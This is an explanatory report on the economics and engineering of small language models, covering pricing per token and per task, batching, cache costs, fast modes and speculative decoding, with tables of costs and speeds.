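# Whether small language models justify themselves: speed, on-device use and price

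## What is a small language model, and what would justify one?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on very large amounts of it, and can therefore answer questions, summarize documents and write code. The largest models need racks of specialized chips in a data center, while the smallest fit on a phone. Small models do worse than large ones on difficult work, but their defenders argue that they are worth building because they can answer sooner, cost less and can run on a device the user owns.

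The difference in price is the easiest to see. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember each cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written, with higher rates for very long prompts. (A token, the unit of text by which providers bill, is about three quarters of an English word.) Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8 and $40, eighty times as much. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on a blog, pointed out this gap but warned that comparing prices per token "doesn't really make sense these days".

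### Parameters, tokens and effort

A language model's size is measured by its parameters, the learned numbers that make it up. Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. In this report, a small language model is one with up to roughly 10 billion parameters that can run on a single consumer device.

Size on disk also depends on how many bits are used to store each parameter. Quantization stores parameters with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some quality. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter; at sixteen bits they would take up 5.6 terabytes. A model with 3 billion parameters would take up 6 gigabytes at sixteen bits and 1.5 gigabytes at four.

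Small models often get part of their ability from larger ones through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs. Doubleword's *muse glimmer 30b*, a vendor's page for a Meta model with 30 billion parameters, describes the model as distilled from the larger Muse Spark. So small models seldom remove the need for large ones, since someone has to pay for the larger model first.

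Providers publish list prices per million input tokens and per million output tokens. The same page of text can cost different amounts on two models with the same list price, because models split text into tokens differently. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that one long prompt took about 1.25 times as many tokens with Haiku 5.5 as with its predecessor, Haiku 4.5.

The larger complication is reasoning tokens, which a model writes while working towards an answer and which providers bill as output. Most current models have an effort setting that controls how many they use. Willison asked Haiku 5.5 for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle at several settings. At low effort the drawing took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents. At maximum effort it took 5 minutes and 9 seconds and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much at the same list price.

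Cost per task therefore matters more to a buyer. It is the cost of a finished piece of work, counting all tokens and attempts. The testing company Artificial Analysis estimates it by running models through its Intelligence Index, a composite of several evaluations. In Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Ember and Haiku 5.5 reach the same score at maximum effort, but a task costs $0.14 with Ember and $0.41 with Haiku.

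### Two things that people call small

People use "small" for two kinds of model, and much confusion about whether small models are worthwhile comes from treating evidence about one kind as evidence about the other.

By "small language model", researchers usually mean one whose size anyone can check because its developer has released the parameters for download. *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 such models from 24 organizations, with between 100 million and 5 billion parameters, a range meant to cover devices from smartwatches to tablets. The upper limit is a convention. A well-equipped desktop computer can hold a larger model than a phone can, and Doubleword advertises the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer as being of "consumer hardware scale".

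Companies that sell access to models over the internet use "small" more loosely. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* product page calls Haiku the most capable "small model" the company has released, and Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) makes the claim in its title, but neither company attaches a number to the word. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* overview for developers lists prices, the longest prompt and a latency class ("Fastest"), but no parameter count. Meta did not disclose the size of Muse Spark either, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A better name for these products is the lower tier, meaning the cheapest general model a provider sells through its API, the interface other software uses to call a model. A provider's flagship is the most capable model it sells at a given time.

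Outsiders infer the size of a lower-tier model from its price and speed, but both are weak evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna, the predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when OpenAI previewed it in June 2026. On July 30, OpenAI cut both prices by 80 percent. Nothing suggests that the model shrank in those five weeks. OpenAI credited more efficient serving software, but by its own figures that software had lowered serving costs by only 20 percent, so most of the price cut must have had another cause.

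Speed is also an unreliable guide to a model's size. Providers can run the same large model faster for customers who pay extra. Even among models of known size on the same hardware, Lu and colleagues found one with 25 percent more parameters than another that was 32 percent quicker to begin its answer. A cheap, fast model may be small, or it may be fairly large and either well engineered or sold at a thin margin.

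Nobody can put Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna on a phone, because the companies don't release the parameters. Only speed and price can justify these lower-tier models. Speed, price and on-device use can all justify a 3-billion-parameter model on a laptop, but Haiku's test scores are not evidence of how well that model performs.

### What each reason has to show

Speed matters when someone is waiting for the answer. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for chat, voice agents and live support, where a pause of several seconds can ruin the product. Speed here means the time until a usable answer arrives, which depends on the wait before the first word, the pace of writing and the number of tokens written, including reasoning tokens. A small model that needs five minutes of reasoning to reach a good answer has lost its speed advantage, as the pelican example shows. To justify itself on speed, a small model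 has to deliver an acceptable answer sooner than any alternative the customer could afford, by a margin that matters to whoever is waiting.

On-device use has a different test, because the largest models, such as Kimi K3, don't fit on a phone. A phone with a connection can still call a model in a data center, so the small model must do the job tolerably and offer something the call cannot: an answer without a network, a document that never leaves the device, or no bill for each request. Lu and colleagues noted that by 2024 Chrome, Edge and Opera all offered access to a local model (one that runs on hardware the user owns) and that new Google and Samsung phones came with one built in. Manufacturers evidently thought the feature was worth including, but that doesn't show that users would miss it.

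The price of a small model should be measured as cost per task, at a quality the buyer will accept. Ember scores 8 points below Meta's larger Muse Wonder on the Artificial Analysis index, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. Whether it saves money depends on the work. The 8 points may not matter for sorting customer emails, but if they cause software to fail, the repairs can cost many times what the buyer saved.

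A small model is justified if, for some real work, nothing else gives an acceptable result as cheaply, quickly or privately. One substantial kind of work is enough, and the small model need not be the best at it. But the standard is still demanding, because the small model has to be compared with every way of buying a larger one. The usual comparison is with a flagship at full price and full effort, which is the easiest to beat.

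### The rivals

There are five alternatives to a small model: the flagship as normally sold, the flagship at low effort, the flagship in a fast mode or a discounted batch mode, a mid-sized model, and next year's cheaper model.

For simple, repetitive work, a lower-tier model is a much better buy than a flagship as normally sold. Suppose a company wants to label a million support messages, each 500 tokens long, with a 10-token answer and no reasoning. At November 2026 prices, that costs $55 with a lower-tier model and $4,400 with Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the lower-tier model is the clear choice if both get nearly all the labels right.

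Lowering the effort setting makes the flagship more competitive with small models on tasks with short prompts and long deliberation, but makes little difference on sorting and extraction. Willison's pelican drawing cost 88.71 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 11.55 cents at "high", two steps down. The lower figure is about three and a half times Haiku's 3.4 cents at maximum effort, far less than eighty times. These are single runs of a whimsical test and prove little about quality, but they show how much the effort setting can change the comparison. Lowering the effort doesn't reduce the cost of input, however. In the support-message example, input accounts for $4,000 of the flagship's $4,400, so the flagship would still cost more than seventy times as much as the small model even if it wrote nothing.

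Fast modes for larger models weaken the speed argument for small ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster at double the price, $16 and $80. Moonshot sells a similar option for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A customer who cares about speed and quality but not much about price may therefore not need a small model.

In batch mode, the customer accepts a delay and pays less. Anthropic takes 50 percent off Haiku 5.5 this way. A flagship with the same discount would still cost forty times Haiku's ordinary price and eighty times Haiku's batch price, so batching alone cannot close the gap. Batching matters more when the two models are already close in price.

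Mid-sized models cost ten to twenty times as much as the lower tier but well below the flagships. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 and $5 per million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10. In November, Willison noticed in the Artificial Analysis results that Terra at low effort was on the efficiency frontier, meaning that no other model scored higher at the same or lower cost per task. Its cost per task fell within the range that Haiku 5.5 covers at its various effort settings. A more capable model at low effort can evidently be a better purchase than a cheaper one at high effort, and a buyer who compares only the cheapest and most expensive models will miss it.

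A small model also competes with models that have not been released yet. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* claimed coding performance similar to that of Claude Sonnet 4, then five months old, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. A year later, Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 at a tenth of the list price. The cycle can be even faster. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna at higher effort matched GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship that summer, on OpenAI's internal test of factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

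A cheaper model released next year could replace any particular small model, but it is much less of a threat to small models as a class, because it may well be small itself. The risk is greatest for plans that take years to pay off, such as buying hardware to run a local model or training one for a single task. Next year's model doesn't matter to someone who needs a million messages labeled this week.

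## Why is a smaller model cheaper and faster to run?

The cost of running a language model depends mostly on how much arithmetic the chips do for each token and how much data they fetch from memory. A smaller model has fewer parameters, so it needs less of both. The saving is often less than proportional to the reduction in size, though, because a provider that serves many people at once can spread some of a large model's costs among them.

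### One request, step by step

Suppose someone pastes in a 2,000-token document and asks for a summary. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes all 2,000 tokens in a single pass, so it fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it 2,000 times. In the second phase, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each new token takes another pass, in which the chip fetches every parameter again and uses it once.

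Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, takes up 16 gigabytes at sixteen bits per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, reads about 3.3 terabytes per second from its memory, so it needs about 5 milliseconds to read the whole model once. Each token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the chip can do about a quadrillion operations per second. The arithmetic therefore takes about 32 milliseconds for a 2,000-token prompt and 0.016 milliseconds for a single output token. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, when the model processes the prompt. In decode, when the model generates output one token at a time, the arithmetic takes about one three-hundredth as long as reading the model from memory, and the chip's computing units are idle for the rest of the time.

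Idle units still cost money, so output tokens cost more to produce than input tokens. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that at practical speeds chips do three to five times less useful work per second when generating output (decode) than when processing input (prefill). In November's price lists, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both cost five times as much per output token as per input token, which fits that estimate well.

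### The speed limit for one user

For one person using one model, the reading time gives a simple ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, so its speed is limited by how fast the device can read them from memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes up 4 gigabytes. If the device's memory delivers 60 gigabytes per second, the model can write at most 15 tokens, or about eleven words, per second. At 120 gigabytes per second, the limit is 30 tokens. A dense model ten times as large could write at most 1.5 and 3 tokens per second on the same two devices, if it fitted in their memory.

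A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Most of its parameters are divided into blocks called experts, and a small router inside the model picks a few experts each time. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters in total and 32 billion active parameters, meaning those used for any one token. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes of memory but reads only 16 gigabytes per token.

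SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications and benchmarks, lists Nvidia's B200 as holding 180 gigabytes and reading 8 terabytes per second. At that bandwidth, the rule gives a single user a ceiling of 500 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6 and 2,000 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Kimi's ceiling is only four times lower, even though the model is 125 times as large.

Kimi's active parameters determine how much arithmetic it does, but its operator has to pay for enough memory to hold all its parameters, because the router may pick any expert next. Those parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so Kimi needs at least three B200s, while the small model fills about 2 percent of one B200's memory.

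No provider sells Kimi K2.6 at close to 500 tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put its speed on Moonshot's own service at around 35. Much of the difference comes from the same chips serving many other users at once.

### Batching: many users, one read

A provider batches requests from many people, so the chip reads the parameters once to generate one token for each person. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, Llama 3 8B would generate about 200 tokens per second for one person, at a cost of about $2.70 per million tokens. With 300 people in the batch, the chip does 300 times as much arithmetic in time it would otherwise spend idle. Each person still gets about 200 tokens per second, but a million tokens cost about one cent. Beyond 300 people, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so each extra person slows the others down without lowering the cost per token.

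In Erdil's formula, that threshold equals the bytes per parameter times the chip's operations per second, divided by twice the memory bandwidth, so it doesn't depend on the model's size. A dense model with 80 billion parameters needs the same 300 people as one with 8 billion, on hardware that can hold it. Once both batches are full, reading the weights hardly matters for either model, and the remaining difference is arithmetic, which is ten times greater for the larger one.

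Mixture-of-experts models need much bigger batches, because different people's tokens go to different experts. If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token and the router chooses at random, a batch of one reads 3 percent of the experts, a batch of 32 reads 64 percent and a batch of 100 reads 96 percent. The chips then read nearly all the experts but use only one in 32 for each token. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, from April 2026, the chip designer Reiner Pope estimated that the best batch size is about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. For a model that activates an eighth of its experts, that is more than 2,000 people at once. Pope estimated that such a system would produce about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of the worldwide traffic that Google had reported for its Gemini models. A large company has enough traffic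 to fill such a batch easily, but a hospital running its own server doesn't.

Epoch AI calculated how batch size affects cost and waiting time for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips, with each person sending 8,000 tokens and getting 1,000 back. Under ideal conditions, a batch of 100 people takes about 0.92 seconds, or 9.2 milliseconds of rack time per person. A batch of 870 takes 1.3 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds per person, so the cost per answer falls about sixfold while everyone waits 40 percent longer. Doubling the batch from there doubles the wait and doesn't change the cost per answer. Pope's rule would give a far larger best batch for this model, but it ignores prompts. Processing 8,000 prompt tokens per person uses up the chips' spare arithmetic capacity much sooner.

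Real hardware falls well short of these ideals. When Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design, the theory overestimated speed about fivefold on average. The best fit assumed that the chips achieved 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their advertised bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. That delay alone would limit each user to 200 tokens per second. It may well be shorter for a small model, but a fixed delay slows small models proportionally more because their reading and arithmetic take less time.

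Measurements show that batching lowers the cost of serving a model, but by less than theory predicts. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a study of serving costs, cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost fell 2.6-fold as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. Perfect sharing would have cut it sixfold. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* also found that the cost falls fastest below about five simultaneous requests, a range in which a small office with its own server would often operate.

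Batching also helps explain why flagship models from different companies run at similar speeds. In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Pope said providers tend to fill a chip's memory with parameters and users' data, then read all of it once per token. On several generations of chips, each read takes about 20 milliseconds, which gives each user about 50 tokens per second. Epoch AI's spot checks in spring 2026 found GPT-5.5 at 30 to 35 tokens per second and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. A small model leaves most of the memory free. The provider can either fill that space with more users, which lowers the cost, or leave it empty, which makes each answer faster.

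### Long prompts take away part of the advantage

The users' data in that memory is mainly the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results (keys and values) for every token in a conversation so that later tokens can refer back to them. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token. But the chip has to read the cache for every token it writes, and each conversation has its own cache, so batching does not spread these reads across users.

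Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculated that the cache for Llama 3 8B at sixteen bits takes up about half a gigabyte after 4,000 tokens and 17.2 gigabytes after 128,000, which is more than the model. The cache also slows the model for a single user. On the device with 120 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the 4-gigabyte version of an 8-billion-parameter model slows from 30 tokens per second to about 27 with a 4,000-token conversation. At 128,000 tokens it would drop below 6, if the device had the 21 gigabytes of free memory needed to hold the model and its cache.

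In a data center, a smaller model saves less when prompts are long. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs 42.9 gigabytes of cache at 128,000 tokens, which is only two and a half times as much as the smaller Llama 3 needs, although its parameters take up almost nine times as much memory. A provider that serves long conversations in big batches spends most of its decode time reading caches, so the saving from using the smaller model falls from almost ninefold towards two and a half times.

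A small model can even need more cache memory than a much larger one. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with about 700 billion parameters, stores its keys and values in a compressed form. By Erdil's figures, it needs about 60 kilobytes of cache per token of conversation, while Llama 3 8B needs about 130. The compression requires extra arithmetic, and small models can also be designed to use less cache. In Patel and Singh's list, Google's Gemma 2B has a cache of just 2.4 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens. Still, a buyer can't assume that the smaller of two models is cheaper to run on long documents.

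The cost of reading the cache matters because most requests are no longer short. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long, many-step work by AI agents now dominates the traffic that providers serve. Erdil calculated the cost for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens in the conversation and H100s at $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million output tokens.

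### What speed costs

A provider can also split a model across more chips, so that each chip reads a smaller share of the parameters and every token arrives sooner. But the chips have to exchange partial results several times in each layer, and the exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. Eventually adding another chip makes the model slower, so the provider can't keep increasing speed by spending more on chips. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, Llama 3 8B reaches that point at 11 H100s and 966 tokens per second, and Llama 3 70B reaches it at 26 H100s and 234 tokens per second.

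Without these delays, each doubling of the cost per token would quadruple the speed. With them, the cost per token rises slowly with speed at first, then steeply, until the model reaches its maximum speed. Smaller models have a higher maximum speed, but not in proportion to their size. Erdil found that the maximum speed of a dense model falls roughly with the square root of its parameter count, so a model a tenth of the size should be about 3.2 times as fast. Google's PaLM models fit this rule closely. At their fastest, the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

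Erdil's full calculation tries many combinations of batch size, number of chips and ways of dividing the work, and keeps the cheapest at each speed. It assumes short prompts and H100s that rent for $2 an hour and run at no more than 70 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 75 percent of their bandwidth. It also assumes that a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, a common way to speed up large models. Each row below shows the point on a model's curve that Erdil expects a provider to choose, assuming customers will pay much more for faster tokens. All three models are stored at 8 bits. The active-parameter figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from Pope's lecture.

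| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second, per user | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 700 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 |

The two Llamas roughly follow the simple arithmetic. The larger has 5.8 times the parameters, costs 4.9 times as much per token and generates text a little over half as fast. DeepSeek-V3 has about half the active parameters of the smaller Llama and runs at a similar speed, but it costs four times as much. Its batch of 247 is much too small, since Pope's rule would call for several thousand. At 116 tokens per second, the cost of reading its huge set of weights from memory is split among too few users. If customers accepted slower answers,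 the provider could use a larger batch and the cost would fall considerably.

The dollar figures are dated because the H100 is now an old chip, but the ratios should hold up better. Pope noted that the balance between a chip's arithmetic and its memory bandwidth, which sets the best batch size, has stayed fairly stable across Nvidia's recent generations. Erdil's predictions also roughly matched 2024 prices and speeds, although Erdil's model set the speed limit too low for the fastest provider of Llama 3 70B until Erdil added the drafting trick.

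Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits also cuts these costs without removing any parameters, though it loses some quality. Erdil estimated that storing Llama 3 70B at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 would cut the cost per million tokens from $0.70 to $0.23 and raise the speed from 83 to 122 tokens per second.

### How much should a tenfold smaller model save?

A dense model a tenth of the size should generate text ten times as fast for a single user on a laptop and take up a tenth of the memory. It should also cost a provider a tenth as much to run when batches are full and prompts are short, because arithmetic is then nearly the only cost.

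Prices that Erdil collected in 2024 differed by less than model size did. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips sold Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents. The smaller model had roughly a ninth of the parameters but was only 4.5 times cheaper. It was also 2.7 times as fast, so the provider had used part of the potential saving to increase speed. The price gap should be wider at equal speed, because a large model gets very expensive to run near its maximum speed. Erdil calculates that Llama 3.1 405B can reach at most 122 tokens per second, and only when 48 chips serve a single user.

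When a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, "tenfold smaller" could refer to total or active parameters. Kimi K2.6 has 125 times as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter model, but only four times as many active ones. If a provider has enough customers to fill Kimi's batches, and their prompts are short, the small model should be only about four times cheaper to run. If the provider has only a handful of customers, it pays mostly for idle memory, and the cost ratio moves towards 125. With long prompts, the cache can push the ratio below four.

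The same two models can therefore differ in cost by a factor of four or a hundred, depending on who serves them and to whom. A company that runs its own model for a few dozen staff has much more to gain from a small one than a provider with millions of users does. The cost argument for small models is strongest where traffic is low, but a company with low traffic could instead buy tokens from a provider whose batches are already full.

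It is still unclear how much of the eightyfold price gap between Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 comes from the difference in running costs. If Anthropic ran both in full batches on short prompts at the same profit margin, Fable would need about eighty times as many active parameters as Haiku to explain the gap. Anthropic doesn't publish the active parameter count of either model.

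## If speed is the aim, does the model have to be small?

A customer who pays extra can now get a large model to write very quickly. But the wait for an answer depends on how much the model writes as well as how fast it writes:

latency = time to first token + tokens written ÷ tokens per second

Time to first token includes network travel time, any queue at the provider and prefill, when the model processes the prompt. The model's output includes reasoning tokens, which many products hide. If a model writes 2,000 reasoning tokens at 100 tokens per second before a 300-token answer, the user waits 20 seconds for the first visible word and 3 more for the rest. A small model reads the prompt and writes each token faster, but its size doesn't limit how many tokens it writes.

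### A fast model can finish last

Haiku 5.5 took 7 seconds to draw Willison's pelican in one run and 309 seconds in another, but it wrote at similar speeds in both. Willison's costs imply that it wrote about 1,870 tokens in the short run, or roughly 270 per second. In the long run it wrote 67,647 tokens, or about 220 per second.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which cost twenty times as much per token at the time, drew the same pelican at its highest effort setting in 251 seconds. It generated tokens more slowly than Haiku, at 81 per second, but finished almost a minute sooner because it used only 20,305 tokens, less than a third of Haiku's total.

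Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, gave that prompt to all three Gemini 4 models in November. Hydrogen is the cheapest. Carbon and Argon are larger and cost the same, but Google sells Argon as the faster one.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 10 s, 2,996 tokens | 17 s, 3,964 tokens | 19 s, 5,311 tokens | 233–300 |
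| Argon | 81 s, 10,177 tokens | 92 s, 11,090 tokens | 149 s, 17,158 tokens | 115–126 |
| Carbon | 94 s, 9,153 tokens | 113 s, 11,020 tokens | 251 s, 20,305 tokens | 81–97 |

At high effort, Hydrogen finished in a thirteenth of the time Carbon took. It wrote about three and a half times as fast and produced about a quarter as many tokens. The lower token count had a drawback, because Hydrogen's pictures were much plainer, and Willison called the difference in quality "quite stark". Had Carbon stopped after 5,311 tokens, it would have taken about 66 seconds. These are single runs, and a drawing is an unusual task, but the token counts show why tokens per second can mislead a buyer in either direction.

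### Where the wait matters

An adult reads about four words, or five tokens, per second. A flagship model that writes 50 tokens per second is ten times faster than that, so extra speed matters little when someone reads an answer as it appears. Extra speed does help with text that nobody reads as it appears, such as hidden reasoning, code and the messages an agent sends to its tools.

Voice agents need speed mainly before they start talking. People speak at around 200 tokens a minute, so any commercial model can keep up after that. But if the model reasons for 200 tokens first, the caller hears nothing for 4 seconds at 50 tokens per second, or for a bit less than a second at Haiku's 220. Autocomplete allows even less time. Someone typing 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds, and a ten-token suggestion takes that long to generate at 50 tokens per second, not counting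 network delay or the time to process the prompt.

These limits come from arithmetic, but the evidence on how users react to delay is weaker. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) lists settings where delay costs money, including system outages, live support and shoppers about to abandon a purchase, but supports them mainly with customers' impressions. Willison similarly observed that quick replies from a fast coding model let a programmer stay absorbed in the work. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many seconds people will wait before giving up.

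The case is easier to make for agents, because their delays add up. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes the usual loop, in which an agent writes code, runs a tool, checks the result and decides what to do next. Each step waits for the one before, so a one-second delay per call adds 200 seconds to a task with 200 sequential calls. Computer use, in which a model operates a screen by clicking and typing, works the same way.

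Faster writing shortens only part of that loop. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), by Cerebras, the chip company that supplied the hardware for OpenAI's fastest service, reports that whole tasks on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, finished 5.6 times faster. OpenAI advertised tokens up to 14 times faster. If the tokens did arrive 14 times faster, about 12 percent of the original time was spent on other things, such as running tools and reading prompts, and even a model that wrote instantly would finish those tasks only about nine times faster.

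### Paying to make a large model faster

A fast mode runs the same model with a different setup. A provider can put fewer users in each batch, spread the model over more chips or improve the software. OpenAI did at least the last of these, using its own models to tune the code that runs on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic promise that the faster version is as capable as the ordinary one.

The surcharge for faster output has come down. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. In July 2026, OpenAI offered up to 2.5 times the speed on GPT-5.6 Sol for twice the price, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*. Anthropic now charges double too, so Opus 5.5 in fast mode costs $8 per million input tokens and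 $40 per million output tokens. Moonshot's Highspeed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is two to three times faster and costs twice as much, except for cached input, which has no surcharge.

In OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol reached up to 750 tokens per second during an August preview limited to a small group of customers. On October 1, OpenAI released an Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra that is up to 8 times faster than standard, at six times the price. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate until February 28, 2027, and six times from March 1.

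Small models are therefore no longer the fastest, even within one company's range. Anthropic labels Haiku 5.5 "Fastest", but this is true only at standard speed. In *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, Rijo (2026) points out a footnote where Anthropic acknowledges that Haiku is slower than its Opus models running in fast mode. In that mode, Opus costs eighty times as much per token as Haiku.

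The speeds OpenAI guarantees to large customers are also close together. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists guaranteed speeds of more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, 70 for the mid-sized Terra and 100 for Luna, the cheapest. These are minimums, and typical speeds may differ more. Still, a customer who needed a guaranteed speed gained only 25 percent by choosing Luna over Sol, which cost 25 times as much.

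Whether the surcharge is worth paying depends on who is waiting. The table covers an agent that makes 200 calls in sequence. Each call rereads 50,000 tokens of cached text and writes 500 tokens after a one-second wait. The table uses November 2026 prices, ignores smaller charges and assumes that tools run instantly. It also assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra writes 50 tokens per second at standard speed, 125 in Fast mode and 400 in Ultrafast, and that Haiku writes 220.

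| Option | Time for 200 calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard | 37 minutes | $8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Fast | 17 minutes | $16 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, until February 28, 2027 | 7.5 minutes | $24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast, from March 1, 2027 | 7.5 minutes | $48 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, standard | 11 minutes | $0.15 |

Ultrafast saves 29 minutes over standard Astra for an extra $16, which rises to $40 in March. That is about $33 per hour saved now and $82 after the increase. An engineer's employer would probably pay the lower rate but might hesitate at the higher one. Neither is worth paying for an agent that runs overnight.

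If Haiku can do the job in a similar number of calls, it takes only a few minutes longer than Ultrafast and costs almost nothing. With 50% more calls, it would finish at about the same time as Astra in Fast mode. With three and a half times as many, it would finish after Astra at standard speed. A small model is fast here without a surcharge, but a few mistakes can add enough calls to cancel the time saved.

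Fast modes have limits besides price. According to Anthropic's *快速模式*, the Chinese edition of its fast mode guide, fast mode speeds up output but not time to first token, so the one-second wait in the example stays at one second. A voice agent that reasons very little therefore gains less than a coding agent does.

OpenAI may also drop some Fast requests back to standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. Its *Fast mode* guide advises customers who send more than a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, GPT-6 Astra has no speed guarantee in Fast mode, and customers who must keep their data in the EU cannot use Fast mode with it, though they can with GPT-6 Luna.

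### A small model inside a large one

Small models also speed up large ones through a technique called speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together in one pass. That pass takes hardly more time than generating one token, because a large model spends most of its decoding time fetching parameters.

Each round has three steps:

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, say four, one after another.
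2. The large model processes all four in a single pass and works out which token it would have written at each position.
3. The system keeps the drafted tokens up to the first disagreement and puts the large model's own token there. If all four match, the pass also yields a fifth token for free.

The text is exactly what the large model would have written alone, so a poor draft slows generation without lowering quality. When the large model picks tokens at random from its probabilities, the check uses a different rule. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the system accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens where p exceeds q, in proportion to the difference. Tokens are therefore still chosen with the large model's probabilities.

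The gain depends on the acceptance rate, the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token when it has accepted those before it. At 80 percent, the first of four tokens survives with probability 0.8, the second with 0.64, the third with 0.51 and the fourth with 0.41. These add up to 2.36 accepted tokens, and the large model always adds one of its own, so each round yields 3.36 tokens on average. For k drafted tokens and an acceptance rate a, the general formula is

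tokens per round = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per pass, so it writes 50 tokens per second alone. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, wrote a token every 2.15 milliseconds when serving one user on Nvidia's B300, a data-center chip. At that rate, drafting four tokens takes 8.6 milliseconds, and a full round, including the large model's pass, takes 28.6. The two models together then write 118 tokens per second, 2.4 times the large model's speed alone.

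Longer drafts don't help on this hardware. With 16 drafted tokens, the large model is idle for 34 milliseconds per round, and the speed falls to about 90 tokens per second. Longer drafts do help when the drafter is much faster. The last column below assumes a drafter that needs only 0.05 milliseconds per token, the speed that Manohararajah and Thangarasa expect from a chip they have designed at their company, Exstill.

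| Acceptance rate | 4 tokens drafted on a B300 | 16 tokens drafted at 0.05 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68 tokens per second | 96 tokens per second |
| 80% | 118 tokens per second | 235 tokens per second |
| 90% | 143 tokens per second | 401 tokens per second |

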